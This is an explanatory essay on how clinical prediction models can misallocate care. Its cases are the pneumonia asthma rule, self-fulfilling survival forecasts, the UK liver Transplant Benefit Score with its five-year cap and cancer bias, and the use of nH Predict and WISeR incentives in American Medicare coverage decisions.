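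Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It slightly outperformed logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843, and it too predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, and the researchers suspected that these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, adds heart disease to the list. Nobody had noticed these other patterns in the 1990s because the program that wrote readable rules had produced none about them.

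Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the fault, because those hospitals would have sent the new asthma patients to intensive care too. The researchers noticed the fault because they could read the rule and knew it made no medical sense. A team that can't read its model can still ask which treatments each group received and whether the hospital plans to change them.

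Correcting the model is harder than finding the fault. Setting the weight on asthma to zero gives patients with asthma the same predicted risk as similar patients without it, which is still too low. An expert would largely have to guess how much higher the weight should be, because the records probably contain few asthma patients whom doctors sent home.

### Predictions that make themselves true

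If hospitals had used the asthma rule, they might have noticed the error, because more asthma patients would have died than the model predicted. An overly pessimistic prediction can be harder to catch.

Suppose a hospital has 100 frail patients and 100 fit ones, and enough of a scarce treatment for 100 people. Frail patients survive 40 per cent of the time with the treatment and 10 per cent of the time without it. For fit patients the figures are 80 and 60 per cent. Doctors have treated half of each group in the past, so the records show that 25 per cent of frail patients survive (half of 40 plus half of 10) and 70 per cent of fit ones. A model trained on these records without accounting for who was treated predicts those same rates. If the hospital then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 30 per cent, it excludes every frail patient, and their survival rate falls from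 25 to 10 per cent.

| Who gets the 100 treatments | Frail survivors | Fit survivors | All survivors | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each group (before the model) | 25 | 70 | 95 | 0.73 |
| Fit patients only (the model's cut-off) | 10 | 80 | 90 | **0.85** |
| Frail patients only | 40 | 60 | **100** | 0.60 |

Five more people die than before, yet the model's predictions of who will live now appear more accurate. The hospital would have saved more lives by treating frail patients, because the treatment raises their chance of survival by 30 percentage points and that of fit patients by only 20. Fit patients might still come first under a rule that counted life-years, but they were the wrong group to choose if the hospital wanted to save the most lives. It chose them because it ranked patients by predicted survival instead of by how much the treatment would help.

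van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that such results need no unusual assumptions. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse. Suppose a hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with good predicted survival. If the treatment helps every group, the model is certain to be both. At a hospital that used to treat nobody, the same rise in AUC would be good news, because some patients would have gained a treatment that works and nobody would have lost one. The AUC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what doctors did before. The proofs cover only hospitals that treated everyone or no one, so the example above, with half of each group treated, goes beyond them.

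Calibration gives a better warning, at least for a while. The model predicts that 25 per cent of frail patients will survive, but only 10 per cent do. A hospital that checked only the overall average could easily miss this, because the model predicts 47.5 per cent survival across both groups and 45 per cent survive. If the developers then retrain the model on the new records, it will correctly predict 10 per cent for frail patients. By then the new records include no frail patients who got the treatment, so they give no sign that 40 per cent could survive with it. van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model with perfect calibration both before and after doctors start using it has achieved nothing, because either doctors treated the same patients as before or the treatment made no difference to the patients whose care changed.

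The frail patients are invented, but doctors have a similar problem with patients in a coma. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss cases in which doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome. The patient dies whether or not the prediction was right, so a wrong prediction looks the same as a correct one. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that this hinders learning even when the patient would have died anyway.

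A fixed cut-off can also stay in use after the facts behind it have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10 per cent. ECMO might improve until it could save many of these patients, but the hospital would not find out because it would never use ECMO on them. Some real scores are too pessimistic. Modenesi and colleagues examined APACHE IVa, a statistical score that intensive-care units use to compare their death rates, in records from 40 hospitals. It predicted that 11.0 per cent of patients would die, and 8.1 per cent did. In a low-risk group that made up half of the patients, it predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred.

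Before using a model, developers can estimate survival with and without treatment. In the example, this would have shown survival of 40 per cent with treatment and 10 per cent without. The estimates are less reliable if doctors chose the strongest frail patients for treatment, because the difference would then exaggerate the benefit. Once the model is in use, a hospital can track who gets treated and how many survive in each group, though other changes in care may distort the comparison. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test. Researchers give the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients. In the example, survival would be 45 per cent with the model and 47.5 per cent without it. A trial would need thousands of patients to detect a difference that small, but far fewer to detect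 the fall in survival among frail patients.

### Why deleting race or age does not cure a wrong target

Impact Pro did not use race. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) discuss this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", and object that the remaining data usually carry the same bias. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions. Last year, one saw specialists regularly and cost $10,000, while the other struggled to get appointments and cost $6,000. A model that predicts next year's cost will rank the first patient higher without knowing either patient's race, because past spending predicts future spending well.

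The experiments with different targets are the best evidence on this point. All three models excluded race, but the Black share of the highest-scoring patients ranged from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent depending on what the model predicted.

Deleting age would help the frail patients in the invented example just as little, because that model never used age. If frailty were deleted as well, the model would predict 47.5 per cent for everybody. Every patient would then pass the cut-off, and the hospital would have to choose between them in some other way. In practice, a model would seldom lose all information about frailty, since prescriptions and earlier falls also indicate who is frail.

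Removing an input can sometimes help a model trained on cost rank patients by need. For example, living far from a clinic may reduce a patient's spending without making the patient healthier, so the model might be more accurate without data on distance. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients are selected for the care programmes that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. But removing race from the hospital's records as well as from the model is risky, because Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing Black and white patients with the same score.

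## The five-year limit in the UK's liver allocation score

A model that predicts survival needs a time horizon, and the choice of horizon can affect who gets treated. Since March 2018, the UK has offered many donated livers to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score, which counts only the time patients would live within the next five years. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, expected it to increase the life-years gained from donated livers, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*. The five-year limit mainly hurt younger adults, because most of the years they could gain came after the first five. People usually worry that a goal like this will hurt older patients.

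### How the score ranks patients

Under the old system, the local transplant centre had the first offer of a liver and usually gave it to its sickest suitable patient, so a patient's chances could depend on where they lived. Most centres judged how sick patients were by UKELD, a formula that uses a few blood tests. Livers were scarce. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation from shortly before the launch, reports that of 1,029 people who joined the list in the year to March 2015, 74 per cent had a transplant within two years and 21 per cent died or came off the list without one.

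The new scheme compares patients across the whole country. When a liver becomes available, a computer estimates two survival curves for each eligible patient, which show the chance that the patient will still be alive at each later date. One is for the patient staying on the waiting list, and the other is for the patient receiving that liver. At launch, the calculation used 21 facts about the patient, such as age, cause of liver disease and blood test results, and seven about the donor, such as age and cause of death. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) now lists 16 facts about the patient, still including age, and six about the donor.

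The curves come from regression models, which NHS Blood and Transplant fitted to the records of patients who joined the list or had transplants between 2006 and 2012. The models use Cox regression, a standard method in survival research. It starts with a baseline curve S₀(t) and adjusts it for each patient:

S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …),

where the x's are the facts about the patient and donor and the b's are the weights that the regression estimates. If exp(…) comes to 2 for some patient, and 80 per cent of baseline patients survive a year, this patient's chance of surviving a year is 0.8², or 64 per cent.

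The area under a survival curve up to five years is the average amount of that time the patient would live. The score is the difference between the two areas:

score = ∫₀⁵ [S_with(t) − S_without(t)] dt.

The highest possible score is about 1,826 days. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if the hospital declines, the offer goes to the next patient. The program calculates scores to five decimal places, so a difference of less than a second in predicted survival can put one patient ahead of another. This illustrates Eckersley's point that a scoring system always produces a ranking.

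*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and three colleagues, calls the score AI because it is derived from data and is too complex for doctors or patients to calculate in their heads. A reader objected in the comments that the score is only Cox regression. It is best described as a statistical score, though it is much more elaborate than SOFA.

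The score decides only some transplants. Emergencies, some children and some people who need more than one organ come first. Livers from donors who died when their hearts stopped go to transplant centres, which choose the patient. Most of the other livers go to patients by score, but a random draw reserves one in ten for people with certain rarer conditions, in order of waiting time. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 liver transplants between March 2018 and September 2025. About 2,400 of them followed an offer to a patient the score had selected.

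### How five years reverses the order

Suppose two patients need the same liver. Nadia is 32 and can expect to live 5 more years without a transplant and 30 with one. Peter is 64 and can expect 1.4 years without a transplant and 15 with one. For simplicity, each patient's yearly risk of death stays constant.

Nadia would live an average of 3.2 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.6 with one, so she would gain 1.4 years. Peter would live 1.4 years without a transplant and 4.3 with one, so he would gain 2.9. His score is about 1,060 days and hers is about 530, so he gets the liver, although a transplant would add 25 years to her life and only 13.6 to his.

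| Years counted | Nadia's gain | Peter's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | **2.9** |
| 10 | 4.2 | **5.9** |
| 20 | **9.7** | 9.6 |
| Whole lifetime | **25** | 13.6 |

The five-year limit counts most of the time Nadia would live without a transplant, which lowers her score, but less than a sixth of the time she would live with one. Peter would still be ahead with a ten-year limit, and Nadia would overtake him only if the limit were nearly 20 years. The exact figure depends on the invented numbers, but a ten-year limit could still put many younger patients behind older ones who would gain fewer years over their lifetimes.

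The real score has a further weakness. Narayanan and colleagues report that about 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, and that most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of those years. The first area therefore hardly varies from patient to patient, and

score ≈ 4.5 years − years expected without a transplant, up to five.

So the score mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant had wanted it to also take account of how well patients do afterwards.

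The score gives age so much influence that it can rank older, less ill patients above younger patients in urgent need. A 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* found that older patients who were not ill enough to meet the UK's minimum criteria for the waiting list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with UKELD scores above 60, which indicate severe and urgent disease. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes this conclusion.

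Some of that gap may reflect a correct prediction. UKELD ignores age, and a 70-year-old may well die sooner than a 30-year-old with the same blood results. If so, the older patient needs a transplant more than UKELD suggests, and a hospital that wanted only to prevent deaths over the next few years might accept the score's ranking. The ranking is much harder to defend as a way to gain years of life, which is the scheme's own standard. Because it fails that standard, a utilitarian who wants to maximise life-years should object to it as strongly as a supporter of fair innings does.

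A *Financial Times* investigation made the effect on individual patients widely known in November 2023. As Narayanan and colleagues recount, Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and the health service repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. She then found an online calculator built by a team under Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and saw how strongly the score depended on age. Doctors could not override the score, and patients had no way to appeal.

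Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score highly enough to get priority, however ill they were. This is a stronger claim than Attia's conclusion that older patients outrank many younger ones.

The monitoring figures are consistent with an effect of age, but they don't measure it. The median age of adults joining the list was 55 before the scheme and has stayed between 54 and 56 since. Among people who received livers donated after brain death, the type the score allocates, the mix of ages changed by more than chance would explain, but the statistical test does not show which age groups gained.

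### A warning before the launch

A patient group described the problem in 2015, during the official consultation and three years before the scheme began. In a response that Narayanan and colleagues quote at length, the group said that a five-year cap would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain, and that the scheme did not account for the extra years lost when a younger person dies. It also made a fair innings argument: "Younger patients have not yet had the chance to live their lives." Finally, it pointed out that children had priority for some livers, while young adults had to compete with everyone else.

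The developers set the limit at five years because five years of follow-up data were readily available and longer follow-up was not. The records they used ended in 2012, and the working group recommended the scheme in November 2014. For the most recent patients, the developers could have had only about two years of follow-up.

They could have extended the curves by assuming, for example, that five-year survivors would then die at some multiple of the ordinary rate for their age. That would have involved guesswork, but stopping at five years also involves an assumption, because it gives the same result as assuming that everyone still alive on the last day dies the next morning. Almost any reasonable guess about a 32-year-old's later life would have been closer to the truth.

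It is unclear why the warning had so little effect. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the developers didn't realise how severe the age effect was. Even a 2024 paper about the score, which lists the cap among its limitations, does not mention the cap's effect on younger patients. Public descriptions of the scheme also concentrated on its inputs. Someone reading the list of 21 patient characteristics would have found nothing odd about age, which does affect survival. The fault was in the outcome the models predicted, as it was when American hospitals used cost as a proxy for need.

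### When cancer raised predicted survival

The second fault affected patients with liver cancer, who made up nearly a fifth of adults joining the list. The score predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it, and a longer predicted survival without a transplant means a lower score. In the first three years, excluding a period in 2020 when Covid-19 interrupted the scheme, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score, though they could still get one of the livers that centres allocate themselves.

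The cause seems to have been that the developers fitted separate models to predict survival on the waiting list, one using 660 patients with cancer and the other using 3,859 without it. Each model might have been reasonably accurate for its own group, but the groups differed in other ways. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the patients with cancer may have been younger or healthier apart from the cancer. When the program compared the two models' predictions, it could count those differences as an effect of the cancer.

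This fault resembles the one in the pneumonia model that made asthma look protective, but it was harder to spot. Researchers could read the faulty rule in the pneumonia model. The liver score's weights were also open to inspection, but neither of its two models had a weight for having cancer, because everyone in one model had it and nobody in the other did. The fault appeared only when someone changed a simulated patient's diagnosis and compared the results. NHS Blood and Transplant's launch presentation included a patient with cancer who scored 764 and patients with two other liver diseases who scored 690 and 304. These scores looked plausible, but the examples didn't show the effect of changing only the diagnosis.

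NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models' weights and baseline curves on 4 October 2022 to correct the bias, but kept the five-year limit. In May 2023, after discussion in its committees, it also set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, even though the data showed a statistically significant effect. So officials were able and willing to change the models when they thought a result was wrong. In April 2025 the seven patient groups were still asking whether the correction for cancer had worked.

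### The case for the score

The strongest evidence in the score's favour comes from Allen, Taylor and colleagues, whose team included statisticians who had worked on the scheme. They found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, while survival after transplants did not get worse. For patients who would have died under the old arrangements, that matters more than whether the score does exactly what it is named for.

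The improvement has not held in every year. In the three years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of new adult patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. The pandemic disrupted transplants in 2020 and 2021, so the worst figure may have little to do with the score.

It is also unclear how much of the early improvement came from measuring benefit. The scheme replaced regional offers with national ones at the same time, which gave very ill patients access to livers from other parts of the country. Before choosing the score, NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians simulated 2013, with 1,287 patients and 629 donors, under four different rules. The results suggest that ranking by need would have done nearly as well.

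| Who gets the liver first | Died or became too ill | Total years lived |
|---|---|---|
| Existing regional scheme | 93 | 4,581 |
| Patient with the shortest survival without a transplant | **48** | 5,187 |
| Patient with the longest survival after a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
| Patient with the largest difference between the two | **48** | **5,262** |

The last rule became the Transplant Benefit Score. It gained 681 years over the existing scheme, but ranking patients by need alone gained 606 and prevented just as many deaths. The extra 75 years come to about three weeks per patient. Even under the best rule, the total averages only about four years per patient, so the simulation seems to have counted the same five years as the score. If so, it could not have shown how many later years a different rule would have gained for younger patients.

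Clinicians have defended the score in *The Lancet*, where Attia and colleagues had called its treatment of cancer "implausible" in 2023. A reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises two of the replies. Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers, and that they do badly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. They also pointed to the fall in deaths on the waiting list. These points may justify a low priority for some patients with cancer, but they do not explain the fault in the score's prediction of how long patients would live without a transplant. Recurrence affects only the separate prediction of survival after a transplant.

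Qu and Schmelzle replied that MELD, an urgency score that the critics preferred, can make patients with cancer look less urgent than they are. MELD relies on blood tests that show how badly the liver is failing, but a tumour can threaten someone's life while the rest of the liver still works well. Countries that use MELD therefore need some way to give these patients extra priority.

Urgency scores such as MELD also leave out how well a patient is likely to do with the new liver. Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, note that this is why some transplant specialists consider MELD wasteful and are interested in the British score. The five-year limit is not a reason to give up on measuring benefit, since a score covering a longer period could in principle measure it as this one was meant to, though it would need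 predictions that are harder to make.

### Why a calculable goal is attractive

Narayanan and colleagues note that doctors once decided who got a transplant without having to state their reasons. An automated national system needs explicit criteria, which they welcome because people can then argue about the criteria in public. But they think automation also favours utilitarian criteria, because years of life are easy to put into a formula and there is no obvious number for what a patient deserves.

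Narayanan and colleagues give the example of drinking. Trivedi told the *Financial Times* that patients found the age effect especially unfair because younger people were often born with liver disease or developed it as children, while older people's disease more often came from habits such as drinking. No committee would want to decide how many points a drinker should lose, and any number would provoke fierce objections. A score that appears to come from the data lets the committee avoid that argument, even though choosing what to predict is itself a moral decision. Narayanan and colleagues do not oppose utilitarian allocation as such, but they want the public to choose it deliberately rather than get it because it is convenient.

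The argument is persuasive about how committees behave, but the liver scheme shows that a program can include other values. Its rules put some children ahead of adults, give emergencies priority, reserve a share of livers for patients with rarer conditions, and rank those patients by waiting time. None of these rules needed a forecast of life-years. They are separate steps in the offering process, outside the score, and officials could have added one for young adults.

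Judgements about behaviour can also enter the score through its forecasts. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues point out that a patient's hepatitis C status, one of the score's inputs, may partly reflect past drug use, so a model could lower someone's priority because of their behaviour without anyone deciding that it should. Many people might not mind this. In the researchers' survey of 172 British adults, 76.5 per cent thought liver allocation should take account of predictions that a patient will drink less in future, but only 21.2 per cent said the same about a patient's likely contribution to society. However, the sample was small, and the question concerned future drinking, which affects how long the new liver will last, rather than blame for past drinking.

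### The review and the present position

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme in 2024. The seven patient groups asked it to give more weight to years beyond the cap and to re-examine the role of age. They also wanted the score to count quality of life on the waiting list. The score gives no weight to years of illness that a patient survives. One patient, who had a transplant at 39 after more than three years on the list, had become too ill to work or do much except sleep on the sofa.

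PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025) announced two webinars on 23 September 2025 at which officials would present draft recommendations. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. Its response six days later, PSC Support's *NLOS*, describes the main proposals. The draft recommended that the new scheme should not use age as an "unadjusted variable", and it linked these patients' long waits to the weight the current score gives age. It proposed a score based on need that would include quality of life and more clinical factors than UKELD. It also called for an appeals process and a tool to calculate priority scores.

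The current score already ranks people mainly by need, so a needs-based score would mostly change the role of age and what counts as need. Counting quality of life as part of need could help patients whose disease makes them miserable for years without bringing them close to death. QALYs can have the opposite effect in life-saving care, where a poor quality of life can lower a patient's priority.

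Reducing the weight of age involves a trade-off. If older patients do die sooner than younger ones with the same test results, a score that leaves this out will underestimate their need, and more of them may die waiting. Hermsen and colleagues described a similar trade-off in rules for ventilators. The number of livers is limited, so any change that moves younger patients up the list will move others down. A scheme that openly aimed to maximise years of life over a whole lifetime would do this too, and would bring back the familiar worry about older patients.

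PSC Support welcomed the proposals but was concerned about how long they would take. According to the charity, the review found that NHS Blood and Transplant had failed for more than five years to make agreed adjustments to the scheme. The charity wanted centres to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, at least until a new scheme had proved fair, because doctors had used them to help patients who lost out under the score.

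In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that its statisticians were examining the likely effects of the recommendations. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the next phase. Rowe co-wrote Attia's study of the age effect. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's page on the scheme still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the current method, and no replacement appears to have taken effect.

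## Predicted lengths of stay and savings targets in American Medicare

The UK's liver score uses forecasts to decide which patient gets priority, but a forecast can also limit how much care one patient gets. Suppose software estimates that a woman with a broken hip will need 17 days in a nursing home. Her carers can use that estimate to plan her return home. But if her insurer uses it to stop paying on day 17, the forecast has become an allocation rule, and she loses care because she is recovering more slowly than expected.

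American families have accused insurers of using a tool called nH Predict in this way. Just over half of the people eligible for Medicare are in Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a set amount for each member. The insurers must cover nearly everything that traditional, government-run Medicare covers, but they can require doctors to ask for approval first (prior authorisation). An insurer that pays for less care generally keeps more of the money. Much of what insurers spend goes on care after a hospital stay. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) estimates that in 2022 traditional Medicare paid about $14,650 for an average stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and rehabilitation, and $1,907 for 30 days of visits at home.

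The company behind nH Predict is naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, the tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Critics call the tool artificial intelligence, but public descriptions don't explain its method, so it could be a learned model or a simpler statistical score.

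UnitedHealth's insurance business, UnitedHealthcare, says the tool guides care and does not decide coverage. In a statement quoted in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), the company said its support staff use the tool to suggest services and to help patients and families plan the next step. It said only medical directors make coverage decisions, following Medicare's criteria.

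### Why an average stay makes a poor limit

Take 100 invented patients who look the same to the software. Ten of them need each of the stays in the table.

| Days needed | 6 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 21 | 26 | 35 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days lost if payment stops after day 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 18 | 36 |

The median is 17 days, so a forecast of 17 is as accurate as a median forecast can be. If it is used as a limit, it still cuts off half of the patients too early. Those patients lose 680 days in total, about a third of all the days the 100 patients need, and more than half of the loss falls on the ten who recover most slowly. Patients who go home early don't offset this loss, because no one else receives their unused days. A limit set at the mean of 21 days would still cut off 30 patients.

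A more accurate tool would sort patients into groups with less variation. It could not remove all the variation, because recovery also depends on events nobody can foresee, such as infections and falls.

The records are also an imperfect guide to need, because they measure how long past patients stayed. Traditional Medicare charges patients a share of the cost after 20 days in a skilled nursing facility and stops paying after 100. Some people probably left because they could not afford to stay, and a model trained on their records would treat them as having recovered.

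Limits can then distort the records further. Suppose an insurer sets the limit at the mean, 21 days, and later recalculates the mean from the shortened stays. The limit falls to 15.9 days, and then to 13.6 after another recalculation, although the patients need as much care as before. This is another case of a prediction causing the outcome it predicts, like the survival forecasts that led a hospital to stop treating frail patients. It is not publicly known whether naviHealth ever updated its tool in this way.

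### Denial rates at three insurers

The best evidence on what insurers did comes from the Senate subcommittee, whose majority staff examined more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60 per cent of Medicare Advantage members. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7 per cent of requests for care in post-hospital facilities in 2019, 10.9 per cent in 2020, 16.3 per cent in 2021 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 per cent between 2019 and 2022, so the increase did not show in the public figures.

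| Insurer and type of facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare: skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare: inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare: long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana: skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Humana: inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
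| Humana: long-term acute care | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS: skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| CVS: inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CVS: long-term acute care | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare denied about 3,000 requests for skilled nursing in 2019 and about 34,000 in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care for the company. The timing suggests that naviHealth's methods contributed to the increase, but other insurers' figures make it hard to attribute the increase to its tool, nH Predict. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, and its denial rate for skilled nursing was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. CVS, which the subcommittee did not link to nH Predict, denied a larger share of these requests than UnitedHealthcare in every year.

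The table counts denied requests for admission, while the families' complaint about nH Predict is mostly that payment stopped too soon after patients were admitted. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the tool did not decide admissions. A January 2022 presentation about naviHealth described a care coordinator using the tool "to determine optimal" placement, but the company said that this was an error if it implied that the tool decided admissions.

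The subcommittee's most direct evidence on length of stay is a single case from before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth. A patient entered a skilled nursing facility in June 2019, and a naviHealth document projected, based on similar patients, that the patient would need 16.6 days of care. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17.

The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published newer figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and a companion report, both summarised in the Becker's article *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. The insurers studied denied 12 per cent of requests for skilled nursing, with rates at individual insurers ranging from 0.4 to 23 per cent. Denials were more common when naviHealth handled the request than when insurers'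 own staff or other contractors did. naviHealth denied 68 per cent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 73 per cent for long-term acute care, again a higher share than the others.

People who already lived in nursing homes, many of them very frail, had 40 per cent of their requests for skilled nursing denied, compared with 11 per cent for everyone else. A resident who breaks a hip may need daily therapy that ordinary nursing-home care does not include, though insurers may have reasoned that residents already had carers. The insurers' trade body, AHIP, rejects the reports as flawed and, according to Patrick Connole, complains that they do not account for wide variations in the cost and quality of care after hospital. The inspector general also found that patients appealed fewer than one in five skilled-nursing denials, and that insurers reversed 95 per cent of those appealed.

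### The 1 per cent target and the Lokken lawsuit

In November 2023 the health news site STAT published an investigation based on internal documents. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the documents showed a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the tool predicted, and staff who missed it risked discipline. The Senate subcommittee cited STAT's reporting on this point and said that informal pressure on employees is unlikely to appear in computer code or official communications. The evidence for the target is therefore weaker than the evidence for the denial rates, which the companies supplied.

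If the report is accurate, the target matters more than the tool's accuracy. One per cent of 17 days is about four hours, and none of the 100 patients in the example needs a stay that close to 17 days. The target might have applied to the average across a worker's patients, but that would be only slightly easier to meet. Suppose the tool correctly forecasts an average of 21 days for groups of 100 such patients, and everyone stays exactly as long as they need. Chance alone would still put a group's actual average more than 1 per cent away from the forecast about seven times in eight. Staff could meet the target reliably only by letting the forecast influence when patients left. The forecast could therefore work as a limit even if medical directors signed every denial, as the company says they do.

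The same week, families sued in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. Their claims remain allegations. Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days because of the algorithm, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) describes another plaintiff, whose 82-year-old father was recovering from a back fracture. The family says that the company cut off his coverage several times, and that he went home and died after a fall.

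The plaintiffs claim that the company knew nH Predict was wrong about 90 per cent of the time. That figure is the share of appealed denials that the company or a judge reversed. People appeal few denials, and those are probably unusual, so the figure does not measure how often the tool's forecasts are wrong in general.

On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. According to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), he later confirmed that these claims cover only breaches of the insurance plan's terms. Chipman and Graham's *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (2026) explains that the plan materials stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The company could lose for breaking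 that promise even if the tool worked well, so the court may never decide whether such forecasts are accurate or fair.

On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, including any on whether it designed the tool to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In August the company asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally prevents customers from suing over prices that a regulator has approved. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) objected that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier, but the court allowed the change on 1 September. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, shows no trial and no ruling on whether the allegations are true. Humana faces a similar lawsuit over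 the same tool.

### WISeR and payment by savings

Traditional Medicare has seldom required prior authorisation. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began testing it more widely in a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot covers six states (New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington) and is due to end on 31 December 2031.

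WISeR covers selected treatments that CMS thinks doctors may overuse, such as skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. It does not forecast how long patients will need care. Private technology companies check requests against Medicare's existing coverage criteria. Each company uses its own software, so the pilot may include both learned models and fixed rules.

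A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Where traditional Medicare already required approval, its regional claims contractors did the reviews, according to a legal analysis in the Senate record for 14 May 2026 (reproduced by congress.wiki, 2026). The new reviewers have a different financial incentive. When one of them denies a claim after treatment, CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* bases the company's payment on the averted spending, which is what Medicare would have paid for the denied service. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate, and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed.

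Suppose that after all this the company keeps 10 per cent of the savings. Denying a $10,000 claim then earns it $1,000, and approving the claim earns it nothing. The adjustment for accuracy should discourage wrong denials, but only to the extent that CMS finds them, because a wrong denial that nobody challenges looks like a saving.

CMS also requires human review. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS to add prior authorization for traditional Medicare services*, clinicians, not algorithms, have the final authority to deny a service. This protects patients from simple software errors, but it does less to address the financial incentive, because the clinicians review requests for a company that earns more when they deny them.

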